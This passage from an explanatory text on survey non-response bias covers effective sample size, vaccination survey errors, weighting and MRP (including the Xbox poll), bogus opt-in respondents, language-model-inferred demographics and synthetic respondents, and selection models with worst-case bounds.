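*The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) repeated the analysis for 2024 with the same survey series and 60,000 respondents. For Trump's vote share, the effective sample size was between 12 and 22 in every state. Texas had 4,222 respondents and an effective sample size of 19, while Wyoming had 88 respondents and an effective sample size of 17, so nearly fifty times as many answers added almost no accuracy. These figures include respondents who didn't vote. Adjusting for turnout changed the correlation from −0.0044 to −0.0030,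 so turnout explains only part of the error.

### The US vaccination surveys of 2021

COVID-19 vaccination offered another rare chance to check large surveys, because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted the adults who had received a first dose. In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues compared this count with three surveys from January to May 2021. Delphi–Facebook, a project of Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook, invited a random sample of active Facebook users every day. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse contacted randomly selected households by text message and email. Axios–Ipsos questioned members of a standing panel that the polling company Ipsos recruits by mail from randomly chosen addresses.

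| Survey | Typical number of responses | Overestimate in mid-May | Implied correlation | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points | 0.01 | about 8 |
| Household Pulse | 75,000 every two weeks | 14 points | 0.005 | about 12 |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 per round | 4.2 points | 0.0002 | about 140 |

The last two columns are approximate, calculated by applying the identity to the overestimates with a population of 255 million adults and a standard deviation of 0.49. They agree with the study's own calculation that Delphi–Facebook's effective sample size in April was below 10.

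The CDC's count has errors, partly because states report late. Bradley and colleagues used the version published on May 26, which included late reports, and tested how the results would change if the count were still 5% too high or too low. Delphi–Facebook's overestimate would then be between 14 and 20 points and Household Pulse's between 11 and 17, so a benchmark error of that size can't explain either overestimate. The 95% intervals of Axios–Ipsos contained the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 rounds. Delphi–Facebook's intervals were too narrow to see on the study's chart.

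Axios–Ipsos did better partly because it could reach more kinds of people. Delphi–Facebook missed everyone who didn't use Facebook, and Household Pulse missed the roughly 19% of households for which the Census Bureau had no phone number or email address. Ipsos gives a tablet and internet access to panel members who have no internet at home. It also adjusted its results for education and race, which Delphi–Facebook did not. Even after Delphi–Facebook's adjustments, the share of its respondents without a college degree was almost 20 percentage points too low, and people without a degree were less likely to be vaccinated.

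However, neither the tablets nor the adjustments account for much of the gap. For one round in March, Bradley and colleagues left out the 21 respondents without home internet, and the Axios–Ipsos estimate rose by only half a point. When they adjusted that round only for age and gender, as Delphi–Facebook did, the estimate rose by one point, to 2 points above the CDC's figure. Delphi–Facebook's estimate was 11 points above it.

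Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from how Ipsos found its respondents. Bradley and colleagues point out that the relevant N is the number of people at the stage where self-selection begins. Axios–Ipsos gets answers from about half of the panel members it asks, so if the panel resembles the country, self-selection begins with only about 2,000 people. Household Pulse invites about a million people at a time, and if the households it can't contact differ from the rest, the relevant N is the whole adult population. But Ipsos's panel members also chose to join, so 2,000 is the most favorable figure. A small sample doesn't guarantee accuracy, since two of the three other small or medium-sized online polls the team checked missed the CDC's figure.

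*Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pattern in India. The Facebook survey collected about 25,000 answers a week there and overestimated first-dose vaccination by 37 percentage points on average. A telephone survey of about 2,700 people, designed as a probability sample, overestimated it by 14 points. The median effective sample size was 2 for the Facebook survey and 9 for the telephone survey.

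### What the identity leaves out

In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) defended Delphi–Facebook, a survey they helped design and run. They argued that its purpose was to track changes and compare places, and that the identity covers only estimates of a population's average. A random sample would have needed almost 4,000 people to rank the states by vaccination rate as well as the survey did in late March 2021, and 15,000 to 20,000 by the summer. That is far fewer than 250,000, but ten random people couldn't rank 50 states. An effective sample size therefore applies to one use of the data. The hotel's 38 reviews may be enough to tell the manager that the elevator is broken, even though they are a poor guide to how many guests were satisfied.

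Reinhart and Tibshirani also showed that the correlation can rise while everyone's willingness to answer stays the same. In their model, half the population answers at a rate of 2%. The other half answers at 0.5% and is half as likely to have had a vaccine. When 20% of the first group and 10% of the second have had one, the true rate is 15% and the survey estimate is 18%. When those shares reach 80% and 40%, the true rate is 60% and the estimate is 72%. The error grows from 3 points to 12, and the correlation almost triples.

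The same example is also a reason not to rely on the survey for trends, because the survey shows a rise of 54 points when the true rise is 45. Bradley and colleagues found that both large surveys did exaggerate how fast vaccination was increasing. Yang and colleagues take a middle position. In their data, effective sample sizes were larger for changes over time and for differences between men and women than for the overall vaccination rate, presumably because some of the bias cancels in a comparison.

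Inaccurate answers can also produce an error that looks like self-selection. Reinhart and Tibshirani imagine an interviewer so intimidating that everyone in a perfect random sample claims to be vaccinated. Working backward from the error would then give a large correlation, even though nobody selected themselves. This could matter for the comparison with Axios–Ipsos, which asked whether respondents knew anyone who had received the vaccine and offered "Yes, I have received the vaccine" as one of the answers. The other surveys asked about the respondent directly. Some unvaccinated people may have found the Axios–Ipsos question easier to answer honestly, although nobody tested the two wordings on the same population.

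### The correlation is unknown without a benchmark

An aggregator can't calculate ρ from the answers it has, because R is 1 for every respondent. Calculating the hotel's correlation of −0.144 requires knowing how all 1,000 guests felt, and a hotel that knew this wouldn't need the reviews. Official counts exist for votes and vaccinations, but not for most opinions.

Correcting a survey with the correlation from an earlier one sometimes works. Chooi corrected the raw 2024 figures for Trump with the average correlation from 2016, and the typical error across states fell from 13 points to 5. The correction worked because the correlations were similar in the two elections, and Chooi warns that they may differ in future ones.

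German vaccination surveys show how such a correction could backfire. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* (von Glasenapp, 2025) compared 34 survey estimates for people aged 18 to 59 with official records, and in 29 cases the official figure fell outside the survey's confidence interval. Seven of the eight estimates from surveys that began between February and June 2021 were too low, while 23 of the 26 later ones were too high. A correction based on the early surveys would have raised the later estimates, making most of them less accurate. Differences in how the surveys were conducted may explain some of this reversal, but an aggregator borrowing a correlation would face such differences too.

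Applying a correlation from one question to another is just as uncertain. Bradley and colleagues knew how far the large surveys overestimated vaccination, but there was no official count of vaccine-hesitant people, so they had to estimate hesitancy under several scenarios for how its bias might relate to the bias in vaccination.

An aggregator without a benchmark can still calculate how large a correlation between people's opinions and whether they give them would overturn its conclusion. Suppose 10,000 of an app's million users rate it, and 60% of the ratings are positive. If users were evenly divided, a correlation of 0.02 would produce that result, with 1.2% of satisfied users and 0.8% of dissatisfied users leaving a rating. Differences of that size are plausible, since Karaman found larger ones among hotel guests.

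## Weighting the respondents to match the population

An aggregator who can't measure how people's opinions affect whether they answer may still know how old the respondents are. Suppose a city asks on its website whether people approve of closing a street to cars, and 1,000 adults answer. Of these, 900 are under 35, although only half of the city's adults are. Among the respondents, 70% of the younger group and 40% of the older group approve. In total, 670 respondents approve, so the raw approval rate is 67%.

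Post-stratification, which repaired one version of the hotel's ratings earlier, counts each group by its share of the population:

ŷ = Σ W_g × ȳ_g = 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.55

W_g is the share of the population in group g, and ȳ_g is the average opinion of the respondents in that group. The city gets the same 55% by giving each respondent a weight, w, equal to their group's share of the population divided by its share of the respondents. Younger respondents get a weight of 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56, and older ones get 0.5 / 0.1, or 5, so each older respondent counts as much as nine younger ones.

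Half of the estimate therefore depends on only 100 people, which makes it less precise. The usual formula for the effective sample size of a weighted survey is

(Σ w)² / Σ w² = 1,000² / (900 × 0.556² + 100 × 5²) ≈ 360

The 95% margin of error grows from about 3 points to about 5. Unlike the effective sample sizes in the previous section, this one reflects only random error, so it is valid only if the weights have removed all the bias.

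The city loses this precision even if age is unrelated to opinion. If 55% of each age group approved, the weighted and unweighted figures would be identical, but the weights would still make 1,000 answers as imprecise as 360. Weighting on a trait therefore helps only if the trait is related both to whether people respond and to their opinion.

Weighting also doesn't correct bias within a group. If older opponents of the plan are more likely to answer than older supporters, and 60% of all older adults approve, approval in the whole population is 65%. The raw 67% is closer to that than the weighted 55%.

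### Matching several traits at once

Respondents usually differ from the population in more than age. If the city also wants to match sex, education and district, it could define a cell for every combination of traits, but 1,000 respondents would leave many cells empty. The city may also know how many women and how many people over 35 live there, but not how many women over 35.

Raking needs only the total for each trait. The aggregator adjusts the weights to match one trait, then the next, and goes around again until all the totals fit. At each step,

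new weight = old weight × (group's population total / group's current weighted total)

Suppose that half of the city's adults are men, and that most of the younger respondents are men too. Scaled to 1,000 people, the weighted totals change like this:

| | Younger men | Younger women | Older men | Older women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 600 | 300 | 50 | 50 |
| After matching age | 333 | 167 | 250 | 250 |
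| After matching sex | 286 | 200 | 214 | 300 |
| After repeating until both match | 293 | 207 | 207 | 293 |

Matching sex disturbs the age totals slightly, so the process has to repeat. In the last row, men and younger people each make up half of the total. But if the city has equal numbers in all four groups, younger men still count for too much, because raking preserves the link between age and sex among the respondents. This causes an error if younger men's opinions differ from what age and sex would separately predict.

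Inverse-probability weighting starts from people's chances of answering. As Bethlehem's formula showed, a volunteers' average weights everyone by their chance of answering, ρ_k. Dividing by that chance cancels the distortion:

ŷ = Σ (Y_k / ρ̂_k) / Σ (1 / ρ̂_k)

Both sums run over the respondents, and ρ̂_k is the estimated chance that someone with person k's traits answers. If the city has 100,000 adults, 1.8% of the younger half and 0.2% of the older half answered. The weights are then about 56 and 500, so their ratio is again one to nine and the estimate is again 55%.

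When there are many traits, the aggregator would estimate each person's chance of answering with a regression, which requires data on people who didn't answer. A hotel can get this data from its guest list, but the organizer of an open web survey has no such list and has to compare the respondents with a separate, representative survey. The method also can't correct for people with no chance of answering, such as those without internet access, because the sample includes none of them to weight more heavily.

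### Estimating opinions in very small groups

The more traits an aggregator matches, the more plausible it becomes that selection is ignorable within each cell, but the fewer respondents each cell has. Multilevel regression with post-stratification, or MRP, deals with this by replacing the average of each cell's respondents with a model's prediction. A simple version for the city's survey would be

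P(approve) = logit⁻¹(α + a_age + a_sex + a_education + a_district)

where logit⁻¹ is the same S-shaped curve that reward models use, α is a baseline, and each a is the effect of belonging to a particular group. The model assumes that the effects of, say, all the districts follow a normal curve around zero, and it estimates the spread of that curve from the data. This pulls the estimates for districts with few respondents toward what the rest of the data would predict.

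How far a district's estimate is pulled toward the prediction from the rest of the data depends on its number of respondents, n. The district's own average gets a weight of roughly n / (n + σ_y² / σ_a²), where σ_y² is the variance of opinions within districts and σ_a² is the variance between districts. If opinions are about evenly divided and the standard deviation between districts is 10 points, this is n / (n + 25). If the rest of the data predicts 55% approval in a district but all four of its respondents approve, the estimate is about 61%, not 100%. With 100 respondents, the district's own average would get 80% of the weight.

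The final step is ordinary post-stratification. The aggregator averages the predictions, ŷ_j, over all the cells, weighting each by its number of people in the population, N_j:

ŷ = Σ N_j ŷ_j / Σ N_j

The model can predict opinion even in a cell with no respondents, using the estimated effects of the traits that define the cell. The accuracy of that prediction depends entirely on the assumption that people in the cell resemble others who share some of their traits.

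### The Xbox election survey

The best-known success of MRP with volunteers is *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls*, in which Wang, Rothschild and colleagues analyzed a survey that anyone on the Xbox gaming platform could take during the last 45 days of the 2012 US presidential campaign. The survey collected 750,148 interviews from 345,858 people. Men made up 93% of the sample but 47% of the electorate, and people aged 18 to 29 made up 65% and 19%, respectively. The raw answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney, who lost the election.

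The first time people took part, they gave their sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and vote in the 2008 election. Combining these traits gave 176,256 cells. The team fitted one model for whether a person supported either main candidate and another for whether that candidate was Barack Obama. They took the size of each cell from 2008 exit polls of 101,638 voters, because the usual population survey doesn't record party.

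On the day before the election, the adjusted estimate of Obama's share of the two-party vote was within 0.6 percentage points of the result. Across the 50 states and Washington, D.C., the average error was 2.5 points. Estimates for groups such as women or college graduates typically differed from the 2012 exit poll by 1.5 points. Even for women aged 65 and over, who are not typical Xbox users, the estimate was 49.5%, compared with 48.5% in the exit poll. Among the 30 largest groups defined by two traits, the largest error was 7 points, for white moderates.

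The large sample helped here, although size alone does not reduce bias. Only 7% of respondents were women, but that was still about 24,000 people, enough for a model to estimate how women's votes differed from men's. The traits were also unusually informative. Most people vote for the same party from one election to the next, so people with the same party, ideology and previous vote have less disagreement left that could affect who answers. Review sites rarely have comparable information about their users. For a hotel, the nearest equivalent might be each guest's ratings of earlier stays.

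A follow-up shows how much the choice of traits matters. Rothschild, Goel and colleagues (2014) adjusted the Xbox answers first for age, sex and similar demographic traits, then for party as well. They found that much of the movement in the polls came from Democrats and Republicans answering at different rates, and that few people had changed their minds. An aggregator who had weighted only by demographic traits would have reported swings in opinion that hadn't happened.

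The approach also worked in the 2016 US presidential election. *Non-Representative Surveys* (Konitzer, Corbett-Davies and Rothschild, 2017) reports that a forecast based on a single non-representative poll was at least as accurate as averages of traditional public polls, and far cheaper. Those averages are a weak benchmark, though, since polls in several decisive states underestimated Donald Trump that year.

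### Volunteer panels and bogus respondents

Commercial opt-in panels also weight their respondents, with mixed results. In 2024, Pew Research Center wrote that opt-in polls can be about as accurate as other polls for some purposes, such as election polling, but can be inaccurate about the attitudes of young and Hispanic adults. In 2023, Pew had compared several panels' answers with reliable benchmarks and found that the opt-in samples had large errors for both groups.

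In December 2023, The Economist and the polling company YouGov reported that one in five young Americans thought the Holocaust was a myth. The result made international news and was almost certainly wrong, according to Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024). UnHerd reported that Pew put the figure at about 3%.

Much of the problem comes from bogus respondents, who click through surveys to collect rewards. In 2020, Pew Research Center estimated that they made up 4% to 7% of respondents from widely used opt-in sources. They tended to choose positive answers, which don't cancel out as random ones would.

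Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, tested ways to remove them from a survey of 11,114 American adults, which Pew ran just after the 2024 presidential election. Trap questions asked about things that almost certainly no respondent had done. Yet 6% said they used Fizzypress, a social network that Pew had made up, and 10% said they had visited the International Space Station. In all, 18% fell for at least one trap. Mercer compared these questions with an automated screening service and with matching respondents to a national file of registered voters:

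| | No screening | Trap questions | Automated screening | Voter file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents kept | 11,114 | 9,151 | 5,745 | 3,977 |
| Said yes to at least 10 of 15 unrelated questions | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| Lead for Kamala Harris | 0 points | 3 points | 6 points | 7 points |

The percentages and leads are weighted. Matching to the voter file made the data worse because it mostly removed honest people. Only 3% of respondents who refused to give their name and address said yes to ten or more questions, compared with 12% of those who agreed.

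The last row shows that a weighted survey's headline result can be nearly right only because errors cancel out. Without screening, the survey had Harris and Trump tied at 48%, which was right for Harris and 2 points too low for Trump. The genuine respondents included too many Harris voters, while the bogus ones mostly claimed to have voted for Trump. Bogus respondents may name whoever won, since similar respondents in an earlier Pew study favored Joe Biden by 34 to 51 points when asked about the 2020 election. Removing the bogus respondents made the error in the margin larger, although the remaining answers were more honest.

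Weighting can't correct for bogus respondents because it relies on what they say about themselves. Mercer adjusted the sample to match official figures for age, sex, education, race and region, but bogus respondents disproportionately claim to be young or Hispanic, perhaps because researchers want more people from those groups. If a 50-year-old claims to be a Hispanic 20-year-old, their answers are weighted as those of a young Hispanic adult. In Pew's 2023 comparison, errors for young and for Hispanic respondents were on average nearly twice as large as for the whole population.

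AI makes it easier to invent a respondent. Mercer classed about 1% of the written answers as probably AI-generated, but these had a style that was easy to spot, and subtler ones may have slipped through. The survey is also two years old. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) cites Westwood (2025) among researchers who warn that AI-generated content threatens the integrity of surveys. Trap questions catch people who say yes to everything, but a language model could easily answer no when asked whether it has been to the Space Station. It could also give a consistent age, race and education, and the weighting would then count its answers as a real person's.

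### A ranking of chatbots weighted to the census

Weighting can also be used to produce rankings, such as HUMAINE, which ranks AI models. It is run by Prolific, a company that recruits people for paid online studies. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE as a response to public websites where anonymous visitors vote for the better of two chatbot answers. Prolific paid 23,404 people in the United States and Britain £9 an hour to compare 28 models.

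The company recruited similar numbers of participants for each of 22 strata, defined by age, ethnicity or political preference within each country. The strata overlapped, so the same American could count as under 35, Hispanic and a Democrat. Participants chose their own topic and sent at least three messages, each to two unnamed models at once. They then picked a winner or declared a tie, overall and on four qualities, including reasoning and communication style.

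The ranking model gives each chatbot a baseline skill, θ, and adjustments, u, for how much each age group, ethnic group and political group likes it. When a participant compares chatbots A and B, A's advantage is

η = (θ_A − θ_B) + (u_A − u_B) / √3

where u_A and u_B are the sums of the adjustments for that participant's three groups. The probabilities are then

P(A wins) = e^η / Z, P(tie) = ν / Z, P(B wins) = e^(−η) / Z

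Z is the sum of the three numerators, which makes the probabilities add up to 1, and ν sets how common ties are. For example, with η = 0.5 and ν = 0.25, A wins 66% of comparisons, B wins 24% and 10% are ties. Like MRP, the model is hierarchical, so it keeps a group's adjustment close to zero unless the data clearly support a larger one.

The census enters at the next step. Petrova and colleagues average each chatbot's adjustments using the groups' shares of the population and add the result to its baseline skill:

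θ_pop = θ + (Σ W_age u_age + Σ W_ethnicity u_ethnicity + Σ W_politics u_politics) / √3

A chatbot's score is its expected number of points from playing each of the other 27 once, with one point for a win and half a point for a tie. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28. Newer models have since overtaken all of them.

The models' rankings varied more by age than by politics or ethnicity. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans under 35 and second among Britons under 35, but fifth and tenth among those 55 and over. Some of this variation must be due to chance, because many of the lower-ranked models had nearly equal scores. But chance affects the political and ethnic rankings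 too, so it is unlikely to explain why age made so much more difference.

A leaderboard whose voters are mostly young would rank models differently from one whose voters match the population. Weighting corrects for that, but a single weighted ranking still doesn't describe the preferences of either the young or the old particularly well.

The participants were also still volunteers who had joined Prolific's panel and chosen to take part, so those over 55 represent people of that age who do paid tasks online. If such people like different chatbots from others of their age, census weights won't reveal it. The weights also leave out sex and education. Paying by the hour probably reduces one kind of self-selection, since it gives people with only a mild preference a reason to finish the comparison. But all three researchers work for Prolific, which sells access to its panel and so benefits if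 developers come to prefer recruited participants to anonymous voters.

### Inferring the traits of people who post online

Most people who post opinions online don't state their age, income or race, so an aggregator can't weight by these traits directly, but a language model can guess them. Cerina (2025), in *PoSSUM*, tested this on users of the social network X before the 2024 US presidential election. Cerina searched for people who had recently posted about the candidates or topics unrelated to the election, and gave GPT-4o their profiles and posts. The model first screened out organizations, bots and people outside the United States. It then picked the most likely sex, age group, income, race and 2020 vote for each remaining user, along with their most likely 2024 vote.

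Cerina filled quotas for combinations of these traits, excluding users whose group was already full, and then applied MRP. The final poll covered just over 1,000 users and correctly predicted 50 of 51 contests, missing only Nevada. GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, so it couldn't have included the results.

But most of those contests were easy to call. Predicting that every state would vote as it had in 2020 would have been right in all but six. The poll got five of those six right, which is a better measure of what it added. Its estimates of the gap between the two parties were typically off by 7.3 points across the country and by about 3 points in the seven swing states. Only 61% of its 90% intervals contained the result, so they were much too narrow.

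The errors were largest for some of the groups that weighting should help with. Other polls showed Hispanic voters moving 19 points toward the Republicans since 2020, but Cerina's estimate was 1 point. For the youngest voters, Cerina's estimate was 2 points and the other polls averaged 21, though the gap is partly due to pollsters dividing age groups differently. Cerina suspects that GPT-4o relied on stereotypes and often classified right-leaning Hispanic users as white. The users it still labeled as Hispanic would then lean too far toward the Democrats, and giving that group its correct share of the population wouldn't correct the error.

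PoSSUM doesn't avoid self-selection either. Everyone in its sample had chosen to post on X, though nobody had to volunteer for a survey. In a pooled sample from all five of its polls, it overestimated support for the minor candidates Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Cornel West by 3 points or more. Cerina's possible explanations include the kind of people who discuss politics on X and outdated polls in GPT-4o's training data.

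### Predicting the answers of people who stayed silent

A language model could also answer on behalf of people who have posted nothing. The aggregator would describe a person's age, education and other traits, and ask the model what that person would say.

In *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026) tested how well language models' choices match those of real people. They gave the models descriptions of people in Chile, France and Brazil, along with pairs of policy proposals that each person had already chosen between. In the main test, with 1,991 Chileans, the models picked the same proposal as the person 51% to 57% of the time, while chance would give 50%. In France, they agreed 65% to 69% of the time. On a set of Chilean choices held back for testing, the models got at most 61% right, while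 a simple ranking of the proposals by their popularity among real people got 68%.

The synthetic people were also far too alike. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia placed real and synthetic participants on a map of political preferences, where people who make similar choices are close together. The variance among synthetic participants was only 0.4% to 10.5% of the variance among real ones. A model can produce this effect by always giving the most likely answer. If 60% of a group favors a proposal, every simulated member favors it, and the simulation omits the views of the other 40%.

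The answers also depended on how the researchers asked. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed 12% to 31% of the choices. Adding the words "extreme left" and "extreme right" to the ends of a political scale in the description changed 20% to 28% of one model's choices. Rewording the prompt could therefore change the public opinion that an aggregator reports.

Language models predict survey answers better when they can learn from real answers to the same question. In *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models*, Holtdirk, Ahnert and colleagues (2026) deleted half of the answers to a question in surveys from the United States and Germany and had language models fill them in. The best method showed the model 100 similar respondents who had answered. The team then estimated how strongly each opinion was related to political ideology and compared this with the estimate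 from the complete data.

With this method, the strongest language model was about as accurate as a standard statistical technique that fills each gap with a similar respondent's answer and repeats this several times to show the uncertainty. But the model's 95% intervals contained the right value in only 88% to 91% of cases, depending on how the answers went missing. The standard technique's intervals contained it in about 95% of cases, or 88% when the chance of an answer being missing depended on the answer itself. Language models given no real answers did worst, at 60% to 78%. The standard technique took seconds, while the language model took about 15 minutes on specialized chips.

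These tests used small or medium-sized models, and stronger ones may do better. They would still need real answers to show whether their predictions were right, and Wei and Zhu propose a way to combine the two. The aggregator uses a model, f, to predict the opinions of N people whose traits, X, are known, and then corrects the average using n people who really answered:

ŷ = (1/N) Σ f(X_j) + (1/n) Σ (Y_i − f(X_i))

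The first sum covers the large group and the second covers the respondents. Suppose the model predicts that 60% of a city approves of a plan. Among the respondents, it predicts 62%, but 57% actually approve. The model is 5 points too high for the respondents, so the corrected estimate for the city is 55%. Even a biased model can make the estimate more precise, because the survey has to measure only the part of opinion that the model can't predict. If the model explains a share R² of the variation in opinions, the effective sample size grows from n to about n / (1 − R²).

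The gains were modest when Wei and Zhu tested the method on 83 questions from two large US surveys, using census-type records of more than three million people. Models trained on earlier answers to the same questions increased the effective sample size by about 7% to 12% on average, while language models increased it by less than 3%. Language models may be more useful for new questions, which have no earlier answers. For a question about people's health, GPT-5-mini predicted answers about as well as a conventional model trained on 1,000 respondents.

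The correction works only if the respondents represent the population after weighting. Wei and Zhu note that it doesn't remove the bias caused by people not answering. In the imaginary hotel, suppose a model correctly predicts that 70% of all guests were satisfied. It also predicts 70% for the 38 reviewers, but only 37% of them were satisfied. The formula subtracts this 33-point gap as if it were the model's error, which turns the correct estimate of 70% back into 37%.

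## When the opinion itself decides who answers

Weighting can't correct the imaginary hotel's 37% unless the hotel knows how often satisfied and dissatisfied guests write reviews, and it can't work that out from its 14 positive and 24 negative reviews. If 700 of the 1,000 guests were satisfied, then 2% of the satisfied guests and 8% of the dissatisfied ones wrote a review. If only 368 were satisfied, both groups wrote at the same rate, 3.8%. Both explanations fit the reviews perfectly, and so do hundreds of others. Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable when different values of it would produce exactly the same data.

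Statistical tests can't show which explanation is right either. Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008), in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, proved that any model in which answering depends on the missing opinions has a counterpart in which it doesn't, and that the two fit the observed answers equally well. The counterpart keeps everything the original model implies about the recorded answers and replaces only its assumptions about the missing ones. For the hotel, the original model might assume that 71% of the 962 silent guests were satisfied, which gives 70% overall. The counterpart assumes 37% were, the same share as among the reviewers. Molenberghs and colleagues point out that each published test for data missing not at random is valid only if a particular model is correct, which no one can confirm from the data.

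### The range without any assumptions

At least 14 guests were satisfied, because they wrote positive reviews. At most 976 were, if every silent guest was satisfied too. The true share therefore lies between 1.4% and 97.6%. These limits are called worst-case bounds. Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026), in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, give the version for ratings from 1 to M:

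lowest possible average = f × ȳ + (1 − f) × 1

highest possible average = f × ȳ + (1 − f) × M

Here f is the fraction of people who answered and ȳ is their average rating. The range is (M − 1) × (1 − f) wide, so its width depends only on the rating scale and the share of people who didn't answer. The chain of 100 hotels has 3,800 reviews, but its bounds are still 1.4% and 97.6%.

According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran tried such bounds on surveys in 1953 but gave them up because they were often very wide. The economist Charles Manski began formal work on them in 1989, according to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026).

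The bounds become useful when most people answer. If 800 of the hotel's 1,000 guests had answered and 560 of them were satisfied, the share among all guests would be between 56% and 76%, so a majority must have been satisfied. Response rates on review sites are rarely that high. Even when Airbnb offered guests a $25 coupon for a review, only 37% wrote one. Their average rating was 4.41 stars, so the average for all guests could be anywhere from 2.3 to 4.8 stars.

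### Assuming how much likelier unhappy people are to answer

An aggregator can narrow the range by assuming something about the response rates. If dissatisfied guests are k times as likely to write as satisfied ones, then

share satisfied = 14k / (14k + 24)

| Dissatisfied guests' likelihood of writing, relative to satisfied guests' | Implied response rates (satisfied, dissatisfied) | Estimated share satisfied |
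|---|---|---|
| Equal | 3.8%, 3.8% | 37% |
| 2 times | 2.6%, 5.2% | 54% |
| 4 times | 2.0%, 8.0% | 70% |
| 6 times | 1.8%, 10.8% | 78% |

This is a sensitivity analysis, which shows how the estimate changes with an assumption that the data can't check. An aggregator that is confident the ratio lies between 1 and 6 can report that between 37% and 78% of guests were satisfied. It can also calculate that most guests were dissatisfied only if dissatisfied guests were less than about 1.7 times (24/14) as likely to write as satisfied ones. The formula doesn't include the number of guests, so it also works for a website that doesn't know how many customers didn't write.

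Recommender systems, which predict what a user will like from other ratings, use a related method that weights each rating by the inverse of its propensity, the estimated chance that such a rating gets recorded. For the hotel, 14 / 0.02 gives 700 satisfied guests and 24 / 0.08 gives 300 dissatisfied ones. The arithmetic is the same as in inverse-probability weighting, but here the chance can depend on the rating itself. If the system estimates the chances only from traits of the user and the product, it again assumes that selection is ignorable.

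One way to estimate these chances is to have people rate items they didn't choose, as Hu and colleagues did with the music CD. If their students' tastes were typical, a five-star opinion of the CD was more than six times as likely as a one-star opinion to appear on Amazon. But only two students gave it five stars, so the ratio is very rough.

Borrowing response rates from another website is easier but riskier. In Karaman's hotel data, the angriest guests were 2.5 times as likely to post unprompted as the most delighted. That ratio would make the estimate for the imaginary hotel 59%. However, everyone in Karaman's data belonged to a loyalty program and had just completed a survey. Lukewarm guests were the least likely to post, so a site with star ratings would need a separate rate for each number of stars.

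### Heckman's selection model

The economist James Heckman developed a way to estimate the link between answering and opinion from the data, with the help of some further assumptions. Heckman (1979), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, applied it to women's labor supply, but it suits ratings too. A simple version has two equations:

a person answers if a + bZ + u > 0

Y = μ + e

Z is something that affects whether people answer but not what they think, such as a reminder that a hotel sends to randomly chosen guests. The requirement that Z has no effect on the opinion is called the exclusion restriction. The terms u and e stand for all other influences on answering and on opinion. They follow normal curves and have a correlation of ρ. The respondents' average is then

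E[Y | R = 1] = μ + ρσ × λ

where μ is the average opinion of the whole population and σ is the standard deviation of opinion. The value of λ depends only on the response rate. If a fraction p of people answer, λ = φ(z) / p, where z is the point on the standard normal curve with a share p of the area to its right. It falls to zero as p approaches 1. If two groups have different response rates because of Z, the analyst has two averages and can solve for the two unknowns, μ and ρσ.

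Airbnb's coupon experiment has the right ingredients, because Airbnb assigned the coupon at random. The review rates of 24.2% without the coupon and 37.1% with it give values for λ of 1.29 and 1.02. With the two average ratings, the equations are

4.48 = μ + 1.29 × ρσ

4.41 = μ + 1.02 × ρσ

This gives ρσ ≈ 0.26 and μ ≈ 4.15 stars. By this estimate, the average for all guests is about a third of a star below the average for guests who reviewed without a coupon.

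The estimate is valid only if the coupon changed who wrote reviews but not what they wrote. Fradkin and Holtz's results suggest it changed both, since the guests who responded to the coupon rated their stays rather generously. Without that generosity, the coupon group's average would have been lower, and so would the estimate for all guests.

The result also depends on the normal curve. Extending a straight line through the two averages to a response rate of 100% would instead give an estimate of 4.07 stars, fairly close to 4.15. With lower response rates, the choice matters far more. Suppose 5% of a hotel's guests answer without a reminder and give an average of 5.0 out of 10, while 20% answer with one and give 5.8. Heckman's model puts the average for all guests at 7.5, while the straight line gives 10.1, which is above the top of the scale. *Sample selection models for discrete and other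 non-Gaussian response variables* (2016) describes sensitivity to the normal curve as a frequent criticism of Heckman's model.

In *Accounting for non-response bias using participation incentives and survey design*, McGovern, Canning and Bärnighausen (2018) tried several curves when estimating the share of people with HIV in a rural part of South Africa. Of the women interviewers contacted in 2010, 45% agreed to a test, and 27% of the tests were positive. People who suspect they have HIV may avoid testing for fear that others will find out. Late in the survey, interviewers began offering a food voucher, and 58% of the women who received it agreed to a test, compared with 42% of the others. Women who received the voucher were also more likely to test positive, which suggests that women reluctant to be tested had higher rates of HIV.

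| Method | Estimated share of women with HIV |
|---|---|
| Tested women only | 27% |
| Filling in missing results from recorded traits | 28% |
| Selection models with the normal curve | 33% to 35% |
| Selection models with the best-fitting other curve | 37% to 39% |
| Worst-case bounds (95% interval) | 12% to 68% |

The ranges for the selection models cover three choices of Z: the voucher, the interviewer's identity, and both. Some interviewers are more persuasive than others, and managers rather than residents decided where they worked. For men, the estimates ran from 20% to 33%, depending on the curve and on Z, so the method gave a much less definite answer. Interviewers offered the voucher only in the last ten weeks and not at random, which weakens the exclusion restriction. The true rates are unknown, so it is unclear whether the higher figures for women are more accurate.

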